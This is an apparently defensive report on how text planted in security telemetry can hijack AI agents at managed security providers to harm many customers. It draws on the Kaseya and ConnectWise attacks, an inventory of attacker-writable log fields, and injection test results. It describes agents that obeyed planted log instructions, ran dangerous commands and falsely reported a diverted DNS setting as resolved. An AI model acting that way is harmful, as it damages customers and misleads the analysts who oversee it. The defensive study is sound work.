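# Cross-customer damage from hijacked AI agents at managed security providers

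## How one security provider's AI agents come to act for many customers

A managed security provider monitors and defends the computer systems of many customers, from small firms with nobody in charge of security to enterprises with tens of thousands of employees. Many providers sell managed detection and response (MDR), a service in which the provider investigates alerts and also acts on the customer's systems. For example, it can disconnect a laptop from the network or lock a user out of email at night without waking the customer's staff. Analysts used to do this work by hand or with fixed scripts. By 2026, several large providers had given much of it to AI agents, which serve all of a provider's customers from one platform.

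An attacker who has broken into one customer's systems can write text into the records that the provider's agents read. If an agent obeys that text, it may be able to act on other customers' systems as well.

### From a laptop to a response action

Suppose an employee at an accounting firm opens an attachment that quietly starts a command-line program. A sensor, a small program the provider has installed on the firm's laptops, records the event and sends it to the provider. The logs, alerts and files that a customer's systems send to the provider are called telemetry. Firewalls, mail services and cloud accounts also produce it.

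The telemetry goes to a platform that many customers share. Each customer's data and settings are kept in a separate partition, called a tenant, so an analyst who looks up the accounting firm's laptops does not also see a hospital's. A detection rule matches the unusual command and raises an alert.

The alert then goes to a security agent, a language model that reads alerts and calls tools to investigate or respond to them. The model only produces text. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way of connecting it to other systems. A server gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and fields to fill in. The model writes the name of a tool and a value for each field. The server executes the call and returns the result, which becomes part of the model's input and affects its next choice. A run is one execution of the agent, normally on one alert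 or case.

Hovor's *Sophos AI Agents* describes two agents used by Sophos, a British provider. A triage agent starts as soon as a detection appears. It extracts the machines, users and processes involved, links related detections so that they do not open duplicate cases, recognises penetration tests (break-in attempts that the customer has ordered) and assigns a severity. Cases that merit review go to an investigation agent, in which one part plans the steps, another runs the queries, and a third analyses the results and updates the state of the investigation. The three parts repeat this cycle until the evidence supports a verdict, a timeline and a list of recommended actions.

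If the verdict is bad, the next step is a response action, which is a change that defends a system, such as isolating the laptop or disabling the employee's account. For Microsoft 365, Sophos says its analysts can take actions such as blocking a user's sign-in, ending the user's current sessions and disabling suspicious inbox rules. The provider needs standing rights inside the customer's systems to do any of this. It may hold administrator credentials for the customer's cloud accounts or use a remote management tool, which is software for running commands and installing updates on customers' machines. The customer granted these rights on purpose, but they also allow the provider to do damage, since disabling the wrong account locks out a real employee and isolating the wrong server stops whatever runs on it.

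### Why providers pool their customers

The most obvious reason organisations share a security provider is staffing. Attacks come at night and at weekends, and few organisations can pay for a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that watch for them around the clock. eSentire, a Canadian provider, reports that most of its customers have fewer than two people of their own supporting security operations. A provider can spread one shift of analysts across many such customers. AI agents strengthen the commercial case for sharing a provider because they are expensive to build but cheap to extend to another customer. Arctic Wolf (2026) says its own service is roughly twelve times more cost-effective than building and maintaining an agentic SOC in-house, though it doesn't show how it calculated the figure.

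Once a provider has connected a brand of firewall to its platform, it can also offer that connection to all its customers. Sophos (2026) counted more than 500 such third-party integrations in July. Sophos also sells its system to other managed service providers, who run it for their own customers. An organisation can therefore depend on two operators that each serve many customers, its local provider and the company behind the platform.

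A provider can also use an attack on one customer to protect the others. Attackers reuse their servers and methods, so an address that attacked a dentist in the morning is worth blocking at a law firm by the afternoon. eSentire's *Network DataSheet 2021* (2021) describes a global blocklist of internet addresses that analysts update in real time whenever they identify a new threat on any monitored network. At that time, the company's platform recognised more than 12,000 indicators of compromise, and the company added over 200 a day on average.

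A blocklist of this kind is a shared object, meaning a rule, blocklist, playbook (a prepared sequence of response steps) or memory entry that takes effect for more than one customer. Shared objects are useful because they let an event at one customer change what happens at the rest, and an attacker would want to write to them for the same reason.

Providers are now extending the idea to agents' memory. In September, CrowdStrike (2026), a large American provider, announced a persistent memory "across every agent, investigation, and tenant". It did not specify whether those tenants are different customers or divisions of a single customer, and the announcement may include unreleased features. The difference matters greatly for security. If one agent can store a note during the accounting firm's case and another can read it during the hospital's, a model is writing shared objects based on one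 customer's telemetry. A slower form of pooling is already routine. CrowdStrike's *Falcon Complete* promises that every investigation strengthens the detections and AI models that benefit all its customers.

### What agents may do without a person

Providers publish their own autonomy figures, mostly in press releases, and these figures do not all measure the same thing. Sophos (2026) reported in May on a full year of running agents in its MDR service. AI had closed 52% of cases end to end, an automated response took 89 seconds from case creation, and 40,000 customers were on the same operating model. In July it repeated the first two figures and put the number of customers at "over 40,000". Its MDR page still showed 52% and 89 seconds at the start of November 2026, and no newer figures appear to have replaced them.

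The 52% may include cases in which an agent only dismissed a false alarm, so it doesn't measure how often agents changed something on a customer's systems. The 89 seconds apply only to cases that Sophos has authorised AI to resolve. An analyst must judge high-stakes decisions before anything happens, while for high-volume, well-bounded work analysts supervise a system that acts by itself. Hovor's undated and presumably older account describes a more cautious service, in which analysts confirm the findings and take the action.

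Arctic Wolf's figures from August 2026 show a similar pattern. Its agents conduct more than 200,000 investigations a week and close over 60% of cases on their own, as "high-confidence closures". They pass more complex investigations to analysts, and the company has found that about a third of complex cases benefit from a final human check.

CrowdStrike puts more weight on its analysts. When CrowdStrike (2026) launched its agentic MDR service on 24 March, it presented the agents as help for the experts who build and direct them. In a companion post, it said that analysts decide where automation applies, validate response actions and keep authority over novel or high-impact threats. It also reported a median containment time of one minute for automated and expert-led work combined. Playbooks handle known threats immediately using predefined logic, so much of the human judgement about those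 threats probably goes into writing the playbook, well before the alert arrives. In CrowdStrike's separate automation product, customers choose the level of autonomy for each workflow, from human approval to fully autonomous execution.

Smaller providers have gone further with user accounts. Help Net Security's *Pondurance MDR Essentials uses autonomous SOC to tackle AI-driven attacks* describes a service that can end all of a user's active sessions, revoke the tokens that keep applications signed in, and suspend the account until an analyst reviews it. When the service identifies a high-confidence compromise, it acts without waiting for a human and notifies the customer. Pondurance scheduled it for release by 30 April 2026. Blackpoint Cyber (2026) announced a comparable agent for Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts in July, and reported that it contains attacks in under two minutes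 on average and in as little as 21 seconds. At that speed, the supervising analyst will often learn of an action after it has taken effect.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

A language model receives its instructions and the material it has to examine as one stream of text. In a prompt injection, someone places text in that material so that the model treats it as an instruction. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) observes that security logs are unusually well suited to this, because the attacker chooses the contents of many log fields, including the address in a web request and the username in a failed login, and the defender's systems record them by design. In one of the paper's examples, the planted text is written to look like a note from the SOC's administrator and says the entry is whitelisted. The attacker needs no account with the provider and does not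 have to know the exact wording of the model's instructions. A hijacked agent is a security agent that carries out an attacker's instruction with its own valid permissions, although nobody has stolen its credentials or altered its code.

The misuse of valid permissions is the part of the problem that predates AI agents. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler collected usage statistics in a system directory, so it had permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from both the user and the company, with no way to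 indicate which it was using for which file. A confused deputy is a program that misuses its legitimate authority because someone who lacks that authority induced it to. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. Users would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

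The compiler story applies almost exactly to a security agent. The agent's tool accepts the name of a tenant, or customer, just as the compiler accepted the name of a file. The provider's server then checks the credential's entitlement, the set of customers it can reach, as the operating system checked the compiler's rights. The server rejects a request that names a customer outside that set, but if the entitlement covers four hundred customers, a request naming any of them passes. Baig and colleagues stress that no control has failed in such a case, because the system behaves exactly as specified and the specification itself is the vulnerability.

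A language model is also a harder deputy to repair than a compiler. The compiler would have made the same error every time, so a programmer could find the faulty case. A model may respond differently to identical inputs, so Baig and colleagues conclude that a run of passed tests puts a bound on the failure rate but does not rule the failure out. Delegation between agents makes the problem worse. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise invoices. A message in the inbox contains text requesting a payment, and the agent passes the payment request to a finance agent but not the restriction to read-only work. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can authenticate the caller but cannot detect that a stranger's message prompted the call.

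### Text from customer A, action against customer B

Text from one customer could cause an agent to act against another. An intruder at the accounting firm might put an instruction into the username of a failed login, and the agent that investigates the login might then isolate a server at the hospital or add the address of the hospital's payment processor to a blocklist that every customer shares. The blast radius of such a compromise is the number of customers, and of systems within them, that it can harm.

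As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a real attack that used this whole chain. The reason to guard against one is that researchers and attackers have demonstrated individual parts of the chain separately.

Pandey and Bhujang showed that planted log text can lead a model to call an attack harmless. They used synthetic logs and a single small model, gpt-4o-mini, which had no tools to call, so they tested its judgements but not its actions. *LogJack* (2026) tested agents that debug cloud systems and found that they ran commands planted in cloud logs, in most trials for one of the models. Those agents did operations work and did not defend a pool of customers. Baig and colleagues, whose work builds on a data service for hotels, provide evidence about access across the boundary between tenants. When models in their tests asked for data outside the scope of the task,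 a server that correctly checked entitlement granted all 26 requests. The models made these requests after a plausible pretext, not because of injected text, and the requests only read data. The 2021 attack through Kaseya's remote management software showed that a provider's own tools can carry harm to many customers, though it involved no AI agent.

The lack of a known incident is weak reassurance, because several of the services that act without waiting for a person went on sale only in 2026, and a successful attack might be hard to recognise. According to Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production*, attacks on operations agents look like normal incident response that happens to go wrong. The hospital would see its own provider isolate a server, and the hospital and the provider might both put it down to a false positive.

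A provider can design its system to prevent a hijacked agent from spreading damage between customers, even if the model is easily tricked. An agent that holds a credential only for the accounting firm and cannot write to shared objects cannot affect the hospital. The 2026 announcements from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Arctic Wolf do not specify what the credential for a single run can access, so customers have to ask.

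## What the Kaseya and ConnectWise attacks show about damage through a provider

Years before providers began using AI agents, attackers had learned to reach many companies at once through the tools of the firm that looked after them. Published figures show how far the damage spread in two of these attacks, one through the software company Kaseya in July 2021 and the other through its competitor ConnectWise in October 2026. Both companies sell to managed service providers (IT providers, for short), which run other companies' computers and may or may not offer a security service. Neither attack involved a hijacked security agent, but they are the closest evidence available because a security agent holds the same kind of access that these attackers used.

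### Kaseya, July 2021

Kaseya's VSA is a remote management tool. An IT provider logs in to a VSA server, and a small program on each of its customers' machines carries out the server's commands. Weaver (2021), in *What Happened in the Kaseya VSA Incident?*, points out that such a tool needs the privileges to update machines, add users, install and remove programs and back up data, and that the same privileges are enough to steal or encrypt that data. Kaseya hosted VSA for some of its own customers. Others ran the server themselves, and the attack came through those servers.

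An affiliate of REvil launched the attack on Friday 2 July, when many American offices had emptied for the holiday weekend. REvil, a criminal group, developed ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the criminals can sell back the key, and left the break-ins to affiliates. Sophos' *Independence Day* (2021) follows the attack from the server to the encrypted files. The affiliate apparently got in through a flaw in the server software that Kaseya had not yet fixed. Two days after the attack, Weaver reported that a Dutch team seemed to have found the flaw first and was working with Kaseya on a patch when the attackers used it.

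Each captured server then sent a false update to the machines it managed. The client program saved an encoded file in its working folder, which antivirus products did not scan because Kaseya required users to exempt it. The update then waited, for about 94 minutes in the copy that Sophos analysed and for a different random time at other victims. Its next commands switched off the main protections in Microsoft Defender, decoded the file and started it with the client program's system-level privileges. The decoded program installed an outdated antivirus executable that Microsoft had signed in 2014 and made it load the attackers' code. A process with a genuine Microsoft signature therefore encrypted the files on the machine and on any connected network drives.

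Most victims received a ransom demand for $45,000, which would rise to $90,000 after a week. The attackers adjusted the attack somewhat to the size of each organisation, so Sophos inferred that the attackers could identify individual customers on the captured servers. They made no apparent effort to steal data.

Kaseya shut down its hosted VSA service the same day as a precaution and told everyone who ran a VSA server to switch it off. It released a patch on 11 July. REvil offered to sell a universal decryptor, a program that would unlock every victim's files, for $70 million in Bitcoin. On 21 July Kaseya obtained a decryptor from a third party it did not name. By then, businesses without usable backups had been unable to open their files for almost three weeks. Kaseya later said it had paid no ransom.

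Kaseya counted fewer than 60 direct customers and fewer than 1,500 downstream businesses among the victims, and The Record gives similar figures. That is about 25 businesses per direct customer, but this ratio divides one upper limit by another and doesn't show how IT providers differed. The average for IT providers may be higher, because the attackers also targeted companies that ran VSA only for their own machines and had no downstream businesses. An earlier attack affected a similar number of organizations per provider. In 2019, ransomware later attributed to REvil hit more than 20 small local governments in Texas, apparently through a shared IT provider.

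REvil claimed to have infected more than a million devices. That is hard to reconcile with Kaseya's count of 1,500 businesses, since a million devices would be nearly 670 per business. Weaver's rule of thumb is that an IT provider suits a business with more than two computers and fewer than a couple of hundred. Even if every victim had lost 200 machines, the total would have been only 300,000. A few very large victims could raise the average, but REvil was trying to sell a $70 million decryptor and had good reason to exaggerate, though Kaseya also had a reason to keep its own count low.

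People also disagreed about whether Kaseya was a supply-chain attack, which Weaver defines as compromising a software supplier to get malicious code to the eventual victim. Some said it wasn't, because the attackers seemed to have broken into VSA servers directly rather than tampering with the software at Kaseya before its release. Weaver thought the distinction made little practical difference. That seems right for a victim such as a dentist who lost files, since the bad update arrives through a trusted tool either way. The distinction matters more for estimating how many victims an attack can reach. Code planted in an official Kaseya release could have gone to every IT provider that installed it, while breaking into servers one by one reached only those that were exposed to the internet and still had the flaw. This is probably a large part of why the direct victims numbered in the dozens.

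### ConnectWise, October 2026

ConnectWise says that more than 100,000 IT providers use its platform. One of its products, Cloud Backup (formerly SkyKick), copies a customer's email, files and Teams chats from Microsoft 365 so that the IT provider can restore them after an accident or a ransomware attack. *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (Zorz, 2026) explains that an administrator at each customer approves the application and gives it broad permissions. The application then has its own identity in that customer's Microsoft 365 tenant and can read and write data there with nobody signed in. Its credential works in every tenant that has approved the application, so anyone who steals the credential gets the access that all those customers granted.

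In October 2026 attackers got hold of it. Microsoft blames Storm-0940, its name for a group aligned with the Chinese state that has been stealing data since 2021. The group had had less success with ordinary methods. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) reports that it tried passwords on 327 accounts at eight organisations over four days ending on 14 October. More than 151,000 attempts failed, and the campaign was unsuccessful.

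The next morning the group was signing in as the backup application, which gave it access that four days of guessing passwords had not. Huntress, a security company that monitors many small and mid-sized businesses, saw the stolen credential in use from 06:13 to 08:34 UTC on 15 October. The sign-ins went through customers' accounts in a fixed order, a few seconds apart, so Huntress thought a script was working down a list. By 19 October, Zorz reports, Huntress had confirmed unauthorised access to at least 162 tenants.

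After signing in to some of these tenants, the intruders explored customers' directories, changed application credentials so that they could return, and altered identities, groups and privileged roles. Kapko quotes these findings from Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), published on 21 October and updated on 26 October. Burke (2026), in *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI*, relays Microsoft's warning that such changes can remain as a back door after someone has dealt with the original application. Replacing the stolen credential was therefore not enough, and each customer's tenant needed its own inspection.

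Coker (2026), in *Microsoft*, reports that ConnectWise first noticed suspicious activity on 15 October and discovered the misuse of its application identities on 17 October. It suspended Cloud Backup and two connected services the same day. Kovar (2026), in *ConnectWise CTO*, reports that the loss of the service affected more than 2,300 IT providers and that it was fully back on 28 October. The suspension was a sensible way to stop the damage, but it caused wide disruption of its own.

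Published counts of affected tenants range from 162 to more than 2,250, largely because they measure different things. Besides the figures from Huntress and Microsoft, The Hacker News' *Hackers Use Compromised ConnectWise Credential to Sign In* (2026) gives an early count, and Security Buzz's *One Stolen ConnectWise Credential Reached Nearly 1,000 Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026) gives a later one.

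| Reported | Source | What the figure covers | Tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October | Huntress, in Zorz | Confirmed unauthorised access | At least 162 |
| October | The Hacker News | Unauthorised sign-ins | 173 |
| 21 October | Microsoft, in Kapko | Tenants that the attackers tried to enter | More than 2,250 |
| 22 October | Huntress, in Burke | Sign-in activity from the attackers' addresses | More than 1,000 |
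| 22 October | Huntress, in Burke | Sign-ins that appeared to succeed | More than 300 |
| 11 November | Security Buzz | Tenants that the credential "reached" | Nearly 1,000 |

Even the figure of 300 somewhat overstates the number of break-ins. Jonathan Semon, an analyst at Huntress, told Burke that some of those tenants did not have the application, so a sign-in could succeed without giving access to anything. The figure could also be too low for the attack as a whole, because Huntress sees only part of the market. The November figure is close to Huntress's count of tenants with sign-in activity, so it is not evidence of a thousand break-ins. When Microsoft attributed the attack, it had not disclosed how many tenants the group compromised, and no total appears to have come out by early December.

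ConnectWise could not supply the number either. Its chief technology officer, David Raissipour, told Kovar that an attacker posing as the application connects directly to the customer's Microsoft tenant, so ConnectWise cannot see what happens there. Dustin Bolander, who runs an IT provider and a company that insures such providers, told Burke, "We are never going to know how many Microsoft tenants were breached."

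The speed of the attack is also uncertain. Microsoft said the group reached the 2,250 tenants at 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute. At that rate, with one attempt each, the whole list would have taken less than a minute, but Huntress saw sign-ins a few seconds apart for more than two hours. Kapko also gives 2,900 a minute as the peak rate of failures in the earlier password guessing against eight organisations. The two rates may have coincided, or Microsoft's figure may describe the password guessing. The slower pace was still fast enough to be a problem, because the activity Huntress timed was over in 141 minutes, two days before ConnectWise suspended the service.

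The AI that several headlines said carried out the attack belonged to the attackers, so this is not a case of the danger that security agents pose. Storm-0940 used ARTEX, an open-source framework in which a team of agents, running on any language model the user chooses, conducts a break-in from the first survey of the target to the theft of data. Its developer published it for security testing and stopped releasing it openly in October after criminals had misused it. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that most of the group's targeting across the wider campaign failed, though in several cases it gained privileged access within three hours of first choosing a target. How much the agents did alone is uncertain. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* reports that the company's data is consistent with Microsoft's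 account but describes scripted tools with a person steering them.

None of the reports mentions a defender's agent that followed planted instructions. The attack is good evidence of what an attacker can reach with one credential and how quickly an automated attacker can use it, but it doesn't show how easily someone can trick a security agent.

### ScreenConnect and damage that travels upward

ConnectWise also makes ScreenConnect, which technicians use to control customers' machines remotely. According to The Record, an attack on it in 2024 led to numerous ransomware attacks downstream, much as Kaseya's had. *ConnectWise investigates ScreenConnect breaches after reports of incidents at nearly 50 organizations* (Greig, 2026) describes a second set of intrusions, in November 2026, which ConnectWise linked to RMM+, an extension from an independent developer that lets other software run commands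 through ScreenConnect. ConnectWise found extensions of this family in about 400 of its partners' environments, but security firms reported breaches at only about 50 organisations. Each partner had set its own passphrase for the extension, so no single passphrase gave access to all 400. This may have limited the spread, although investigators may not yet have found every victim.

In the same advisory, ConnectWise warned that technicians' own workstations could be compromised while connected to affected devices. The damage would then spread from a customer's machine up to the IT provider, whereas the attacks on VSA and Cloud Backup began at or above the provider and spread down. An attack using a hijacked security agent would have to move in both directions, reaching the provider through one customer's telemetry and then harming another customer through the agent's actions. The November warning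 concerned malicious software and a human technician, but it illustrates that investigating a compromised machine puts the investigator at risk too.

### How a hijacked agent compares

Managed security providers have almost the same standing access that these attacks exploited. The victims, or the IT providers acting for them, had approved the access in advance, so REvil's affiliate did not have to break into 1,500 businesses separately, and Storm-0940 did not need a password from any of the tenants it entered. Customers of a managed security provider also approve access in advance when they let it isolate machines and disable accounts.

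This kind of access also tends to remain after it is no longer needed. Burke (2026), in *MSPs Scramble To Determine Microsoft 365 Tenant Impact*, reports that Robert Cioffi's firm had used SkyKick on only a couple of past projects, but he and his team still had to spend several hours confirming that they were safe. Huntress had found a SkyKick product at one of their customers, but it was already disabled and was not the application the attackers were using. A security agent's credential can also keep old permissions, such as access to a customer that left the provider last year.

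Victims' systems also treated the commands as legitimate. VSA's client program worked from a folder that antivirus products were set to skip, and the sign-ins at ConnectWise's customers used an application those customers had approved. Even specialists find such misuse hard to recognise. In roughly 50 of the organisations it monitors, Huntress saw other ConnectWise applications give themselves administrator roles, which looks alarming. Huntress thought this was probably ConnectWise's normal automation because the software signature matched the company's own, but ConnectWise had not confirmed this when Zorz reported it. A hijacked agent's commands would be even harder to pick out, because they really would come from the provider.

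The comparison with hijacked agents is weaker when it comes to how attackers get in. The Kaseya attack needed a flaw in a particular program, which a patch could close, and the ConnectWise attack needed a secret, which the company could replace. A hijack needs only text in a log that the agent reads. The provider has no equivalent of Kaseya's patch, because the agent's job is to read text from strangers. Attempting a hijack may also take less skill and money, so the rarity of attacks like Kaseya's is little reassurance that hijacks will be rare.

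An attempt to hijack an agent is also less likely to work. REvil's update ran the same instructions on every machine, apart from details such as the random delay, and succeeded wherever antivirus software did not stop it. A planted instruction works on a language model only some of the time, as in the *LogJack* trials. But an attacker can easily write another log line after a failure, and the chance that at least one attempt succeeds grows with the number of attempts.

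How much this unreliability limits the damage depends on where in the chain it sits. If the agent must act against each customer separately, by looking up a tenant, choosing a machine and calling the isolation tool, the model could stop or go wrong at every step, and the damage might end after a few customers. But if the agent can do the damage by adding one entry to a shared blocklist, the hijack only has to work once. Ordinary software then distributes the entry to every customer, about as dependably as a VSA server distributed REvil's update. A hijack through a shared object would therefore look much more like the Kaseya attack than a hijack that proceeds customer by customer.

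An attacker who hijacked an agent would usually have less power over each victim than the attackers in these cases had. REvil's affiliate could run any program with system-level privileges, and Storm-0940 could use whatever permissions the customers had given the application. A hijacked agent can only call the tools that the provider has connected to it. If these can isolate machines and disable accounts, the attacker can cause an outage, which may be serious in a hospital, but the provider can reverse it once it understands what happened. If one of the tools can run arbitrary commands through remote management software, the attacker has nearly as much power as REvil's affiliate had.

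ConnectWise could not see the stolen credential being used, because it worked directly against Microsoft's systems. A hijacked agent, by contrast, acts through the provider's own tool server, which can record the customers involved in every call. If the provider keeps those records and the agent cannot alter them, the provider could at least list the affected customers. It would still have to work out which calls were wrong.

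Kaseya's ratio of 25 is a poor guide to the number of customers at risk, because it comes from an attack that captured servers each belonging to one IT provider or company. A supplier to many IT providers held the ConnectWise credential, and the attackers could try it on more than 2,250 tenants. A large managed security provider such as Sophos, with tens of thousands of customers, is more like ConnectWise than like one of Kaseya's direct customers. How many of those customers an attacker could reach through one agent would depend on which ones that run's credential was allowed to access.

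## Finding where attackers can write text that the agent reads

A provider can't keep outsiders' text away from its security agents, but it can find out which parts of its telemetry outsiders write and which of those parts reach the model unchanged. Published tests give some idea of how often a model follows instructions in such text.

### The fields an outsider controls

A log entry is a row of fields. The customer's system fills in some itself, such as the time, and copies others from whoever caused the event. For example, when someone requests a web page, the server records the address they asked for and the user agent, a line of text in which the browser identifies itself. Someone who sends the request from a script can put anything in that line. Pandey and Bhujang treat six fields as attacker-controlled: the web address, the user agent, the payload of a request, the name in a DNS lookup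 (the query that turns a domain name into a numeric address), the attempted username, and the raw message (an unparsed copy of the whole entry).

Length limits give less protection than the documentation suggests. LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* describes a consultant's experiments with several of these fields on three unnamed models. The consultant had read that Windows usernames are limited to 20 characters, but when he or she sent a failed login with 120 characters in the username and another 120 in the domain field, Windows recorded all 240. That was enough room for an instruction to report the attack as coming from a payroll computer. The model's summary named that computer, which would have sent an analyst to the wrong machine. Microsoft was told about the long fields and decided they did not need an immediate fix. These were single demonstrations, so they don't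 give a success rate.

Ordinary users can write to logs too. Applications commonly copy the input that caused an error into the error message, so anyone who can make a customer's application fail can plant text in its log, as *LogJack* points out. Websites also often send error reports to monitoring services such as Datadog and Sentry, using a key in the page's code. Anyone who copies that key can submit an entire log entry, with a false error and a false remedy. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports that Tenet, an Israeli security start-up, found more than 2,700 exposed Datadog keys and nearly 2,400 of the Sentry equivalent.

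The table lists the main fields to look for, with the access an attacker needs to write to each.

| Field | How the attacker's text gets there | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Web address, user agent, request body | A request to a public website, even one the firewall blocks | None |
| Attempted username and domain | A failed login to a service open to the internet | None |
| Email sender name, subject, body, attachment name | A message to any employee | An email address |
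| Application error message | Input that the application can't handle | None, or an ordinary user account |
| Whole entries in a monitoring service | A false error report | A key exposed on the customer's website |
| DNS name | A lookup of a domain the attacker registered | Often a foothold in the network, though a link in an email may be enough |
| File name, process name, command line | A file saved or a program run on a monitored machine | Usually a foothold on the machine |
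| Notes from another agent | An earlier agent repeats text from any field above | Whatever that field requires |

The last row is easy to miss because the provider's own software wrote the notes. Tenet demonstrated this problem using Seer, Sentry's AI agent. Seer read a false error report and returned an analysis that presented the attacker's remedy as its own finding. A coding agent then relied on that finding and ran the attacker's program. If a provider's triage agent passes its conclusions to an investigation agent, the provider should therefore count those conclusions as text that an attacker may have written.

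### Checking which fields reach the model

Many of these fields change on the way to the agent. A collector may cut long values short, a parser may drop fields it doesn't recognise, and the platform may replace line breaks or angle brackets. The records on a customer's server therefore don't fully show what the agent will read. In *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the DEF CON 34 hacker conference in August 2026, Seymour set out to study this in a real enterprise pipeline by listing the attacker-controlled fields that survive collection into a production log platform, then testing whether text placed in each one reaches the agents and steers them. The published abstract doesn't include the results, and there appear to be no other public figures on how many fields survive in such a pipeline.

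A provider can do the first half of this work without attacking anything. It sets up a test tenant with the same collectors and parsers its customers have. For each field, it generates an event containing a harmless marker, such as a random code followed by a few hundred characters of filler, some line breaks and markup. It then searches for the code in the exact text the model received, so it must keep a record of model inputs. For each field, the inventory should note whether the marker arrived whole, how many characters survived, and whether the line breaks and markup did.

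Markup matters because one common kind of attack imitates the end of a log entry and then adds a false verdict. Removing the characters that make the imitation convincing may make the attack less effective. Shortening a field offers limited protection, because an attacker needs only a few words to claim falsely that an administrator has approved an event. Pandey and Bhujang wrote all their attacks to fit typical field lengths.

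The search has to cover everything the agent reads during a run. An alert may contain only a dozen fields, but the agent will also query the logs around it. Those queries can return entries that never triggered an alert, including raw messages that still contain a field the parser had removed. A marker may also turn up in a case summary after another model has rewritten the text. If the agent doesn't need a field, the simplest repair is to stop sending it. Often the agent does need the field, for example when a strange web address is the evidence of the attack.

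A provider with hundreds of integrations can't test them all at once, so it makes sense to start with fields that anyone on the internet can write to and agents that can take response actions. It also makes sense to retest whenever a parser changes or an agent gets a new tool.

### Why one weak customer exposes the others

A hospital's own defences, however good, do not filter what the provider's agent reads about another customer, such as an accounting firm. If the agent's credential covers both customers, or the agent can write to an object they share, the hospital's exposure depends on which customer's logs are easiest for an attacker to write to.

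This risk grows with the number of customers. Suppose a provider has 400 customers, each with a 1% chance of a break-in during the year. If the break-ins are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^400, or about 98%. Attackers have even more opportunity than this figure suggests, because they can write to most of the fields in the table without a break-in. They need only one customer with a public website, and nearly all customers have one.

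An attacker could also sign up as a customer. For the price of a subscription, the attacker gets a tenant with real sensors and controls every machine in it, so they can plant text in file names, command lines and even computer names. They also receive the agent's verdicts, case notes and recommendations, which an outsider wouldn't see, and can adjust the text until these change. Identity checks at sign-up may deter some attackers, but they don't help if the attacker takes over an existing small customer or works for one. An inventory of attacker-written fields should therefore assume that an attacker fully controls at least one tenant.

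### How often planted text works

Pandey and Bhujang's experiment is the closest published match to a triage agent's work. They generated 200 synthetic log entries for each test, 120 of them malicious, and added an attack to one randomly chosen field of every malicious entry. The model then had to classify each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. They tested all 48 combinations of four kinds of attack, four levels of defence and these three tasks.

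Plain orders to ignore earlier instructions never worked on the classifier, and instructions disguised as encoded text failed at every task. But with no defence, false claims of authority got the model to label 68% of malicious entries benign. Putting each field inside tags and warning the model that the contents were untrusted cut this to 15%, but the rate was 33% when the researchers kept the tags and also limited the model to a fixed set of answers. They suggest that the false claim had already influenced the model by the time it chose an answer.

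Summaries were the weakest point. A forged end-of-log marker followed by a false verdict corrupted 96% of them without defences and 38% with fixed answers. The undefended summaries left the attack out or played it down but hardly ever contained an explicit benign label, so a monitor that looked only for such labels would have missed nearly all of the corrupted summaries. This is a particular concern where the next agent, or a tired analyst, reads only the previous agent's summary.

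Averaged over all attacks and tasks, the success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with the strongest. These averages understate how often a real attacker would succeed, because half of the attacks rarely worked and a real attacker would drop them. For false authority and forged log structure alone, the average fell from about 50% to about 24%.

All of these results come from gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old model that OpenAI released in July 2024. Providers' agents probably run on stronger models. *LogJack*, the test of cloud-debugging agents, covered eight models from seven developers and gave them tools to call. The test software intercepted the models' commands before they could do any harm. It ran each of 32 attacks five times on every model, for 160 trials per model.

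Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ran the planted command word for word in 86.2% of trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o each did so in just over half, Claude Opus 4.6 did in 8.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Llama also ran dangerous commands in 44% of trials with harmless logs, which suggests it tended to act on anything that looked like a repair instruction.

Sonnet never ran the planted command, but in 19.4% of trials it ran a different dangerous command of its own devising. It ran no dangerous commands on the harmless logs, so the planted text apparently changed what it did even when it refused the exact instruction. Sonnet recognised an attack in 71.9% of trials, so noticing an injection did not reliably keep it from doing something risky.

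Telling the models to investigate and report without carrying out fixes brought every model except Llama below 2%, and Llama to 30%. This instruction is simple and effective for an agent that only investigates, but it can't be given to an agent whose job is to isolate machines.

Microsoft's commercial injection filter caught one of the 32 attacks and Google's caught none, although both detected the same text once it was taken out of its log formatting. The successful attacks imitated the repair notes that operations teams write for one another, including made-up document numbers. In five trials of each, GPT-4o never followed the instructions in a crude attack but always followed those in a disguised one.

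At DEF CON, Tenet demonstrated Ghostjacking, an attack that plants text in firewall logs. The attacker sends a web request that Cloudflare's firewall is sure to block. The firewall logs the blocked request word for word, including the planted text, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*. In this case, the text was in the request's user-agent field and was written to look like a scanner's report of a faulty DNS setting. When an analyst asked an AI agent to review the event, the agent changed the setting, which let the attacker divert the organisation's web traffic. The agent then reported the problem as resolved.

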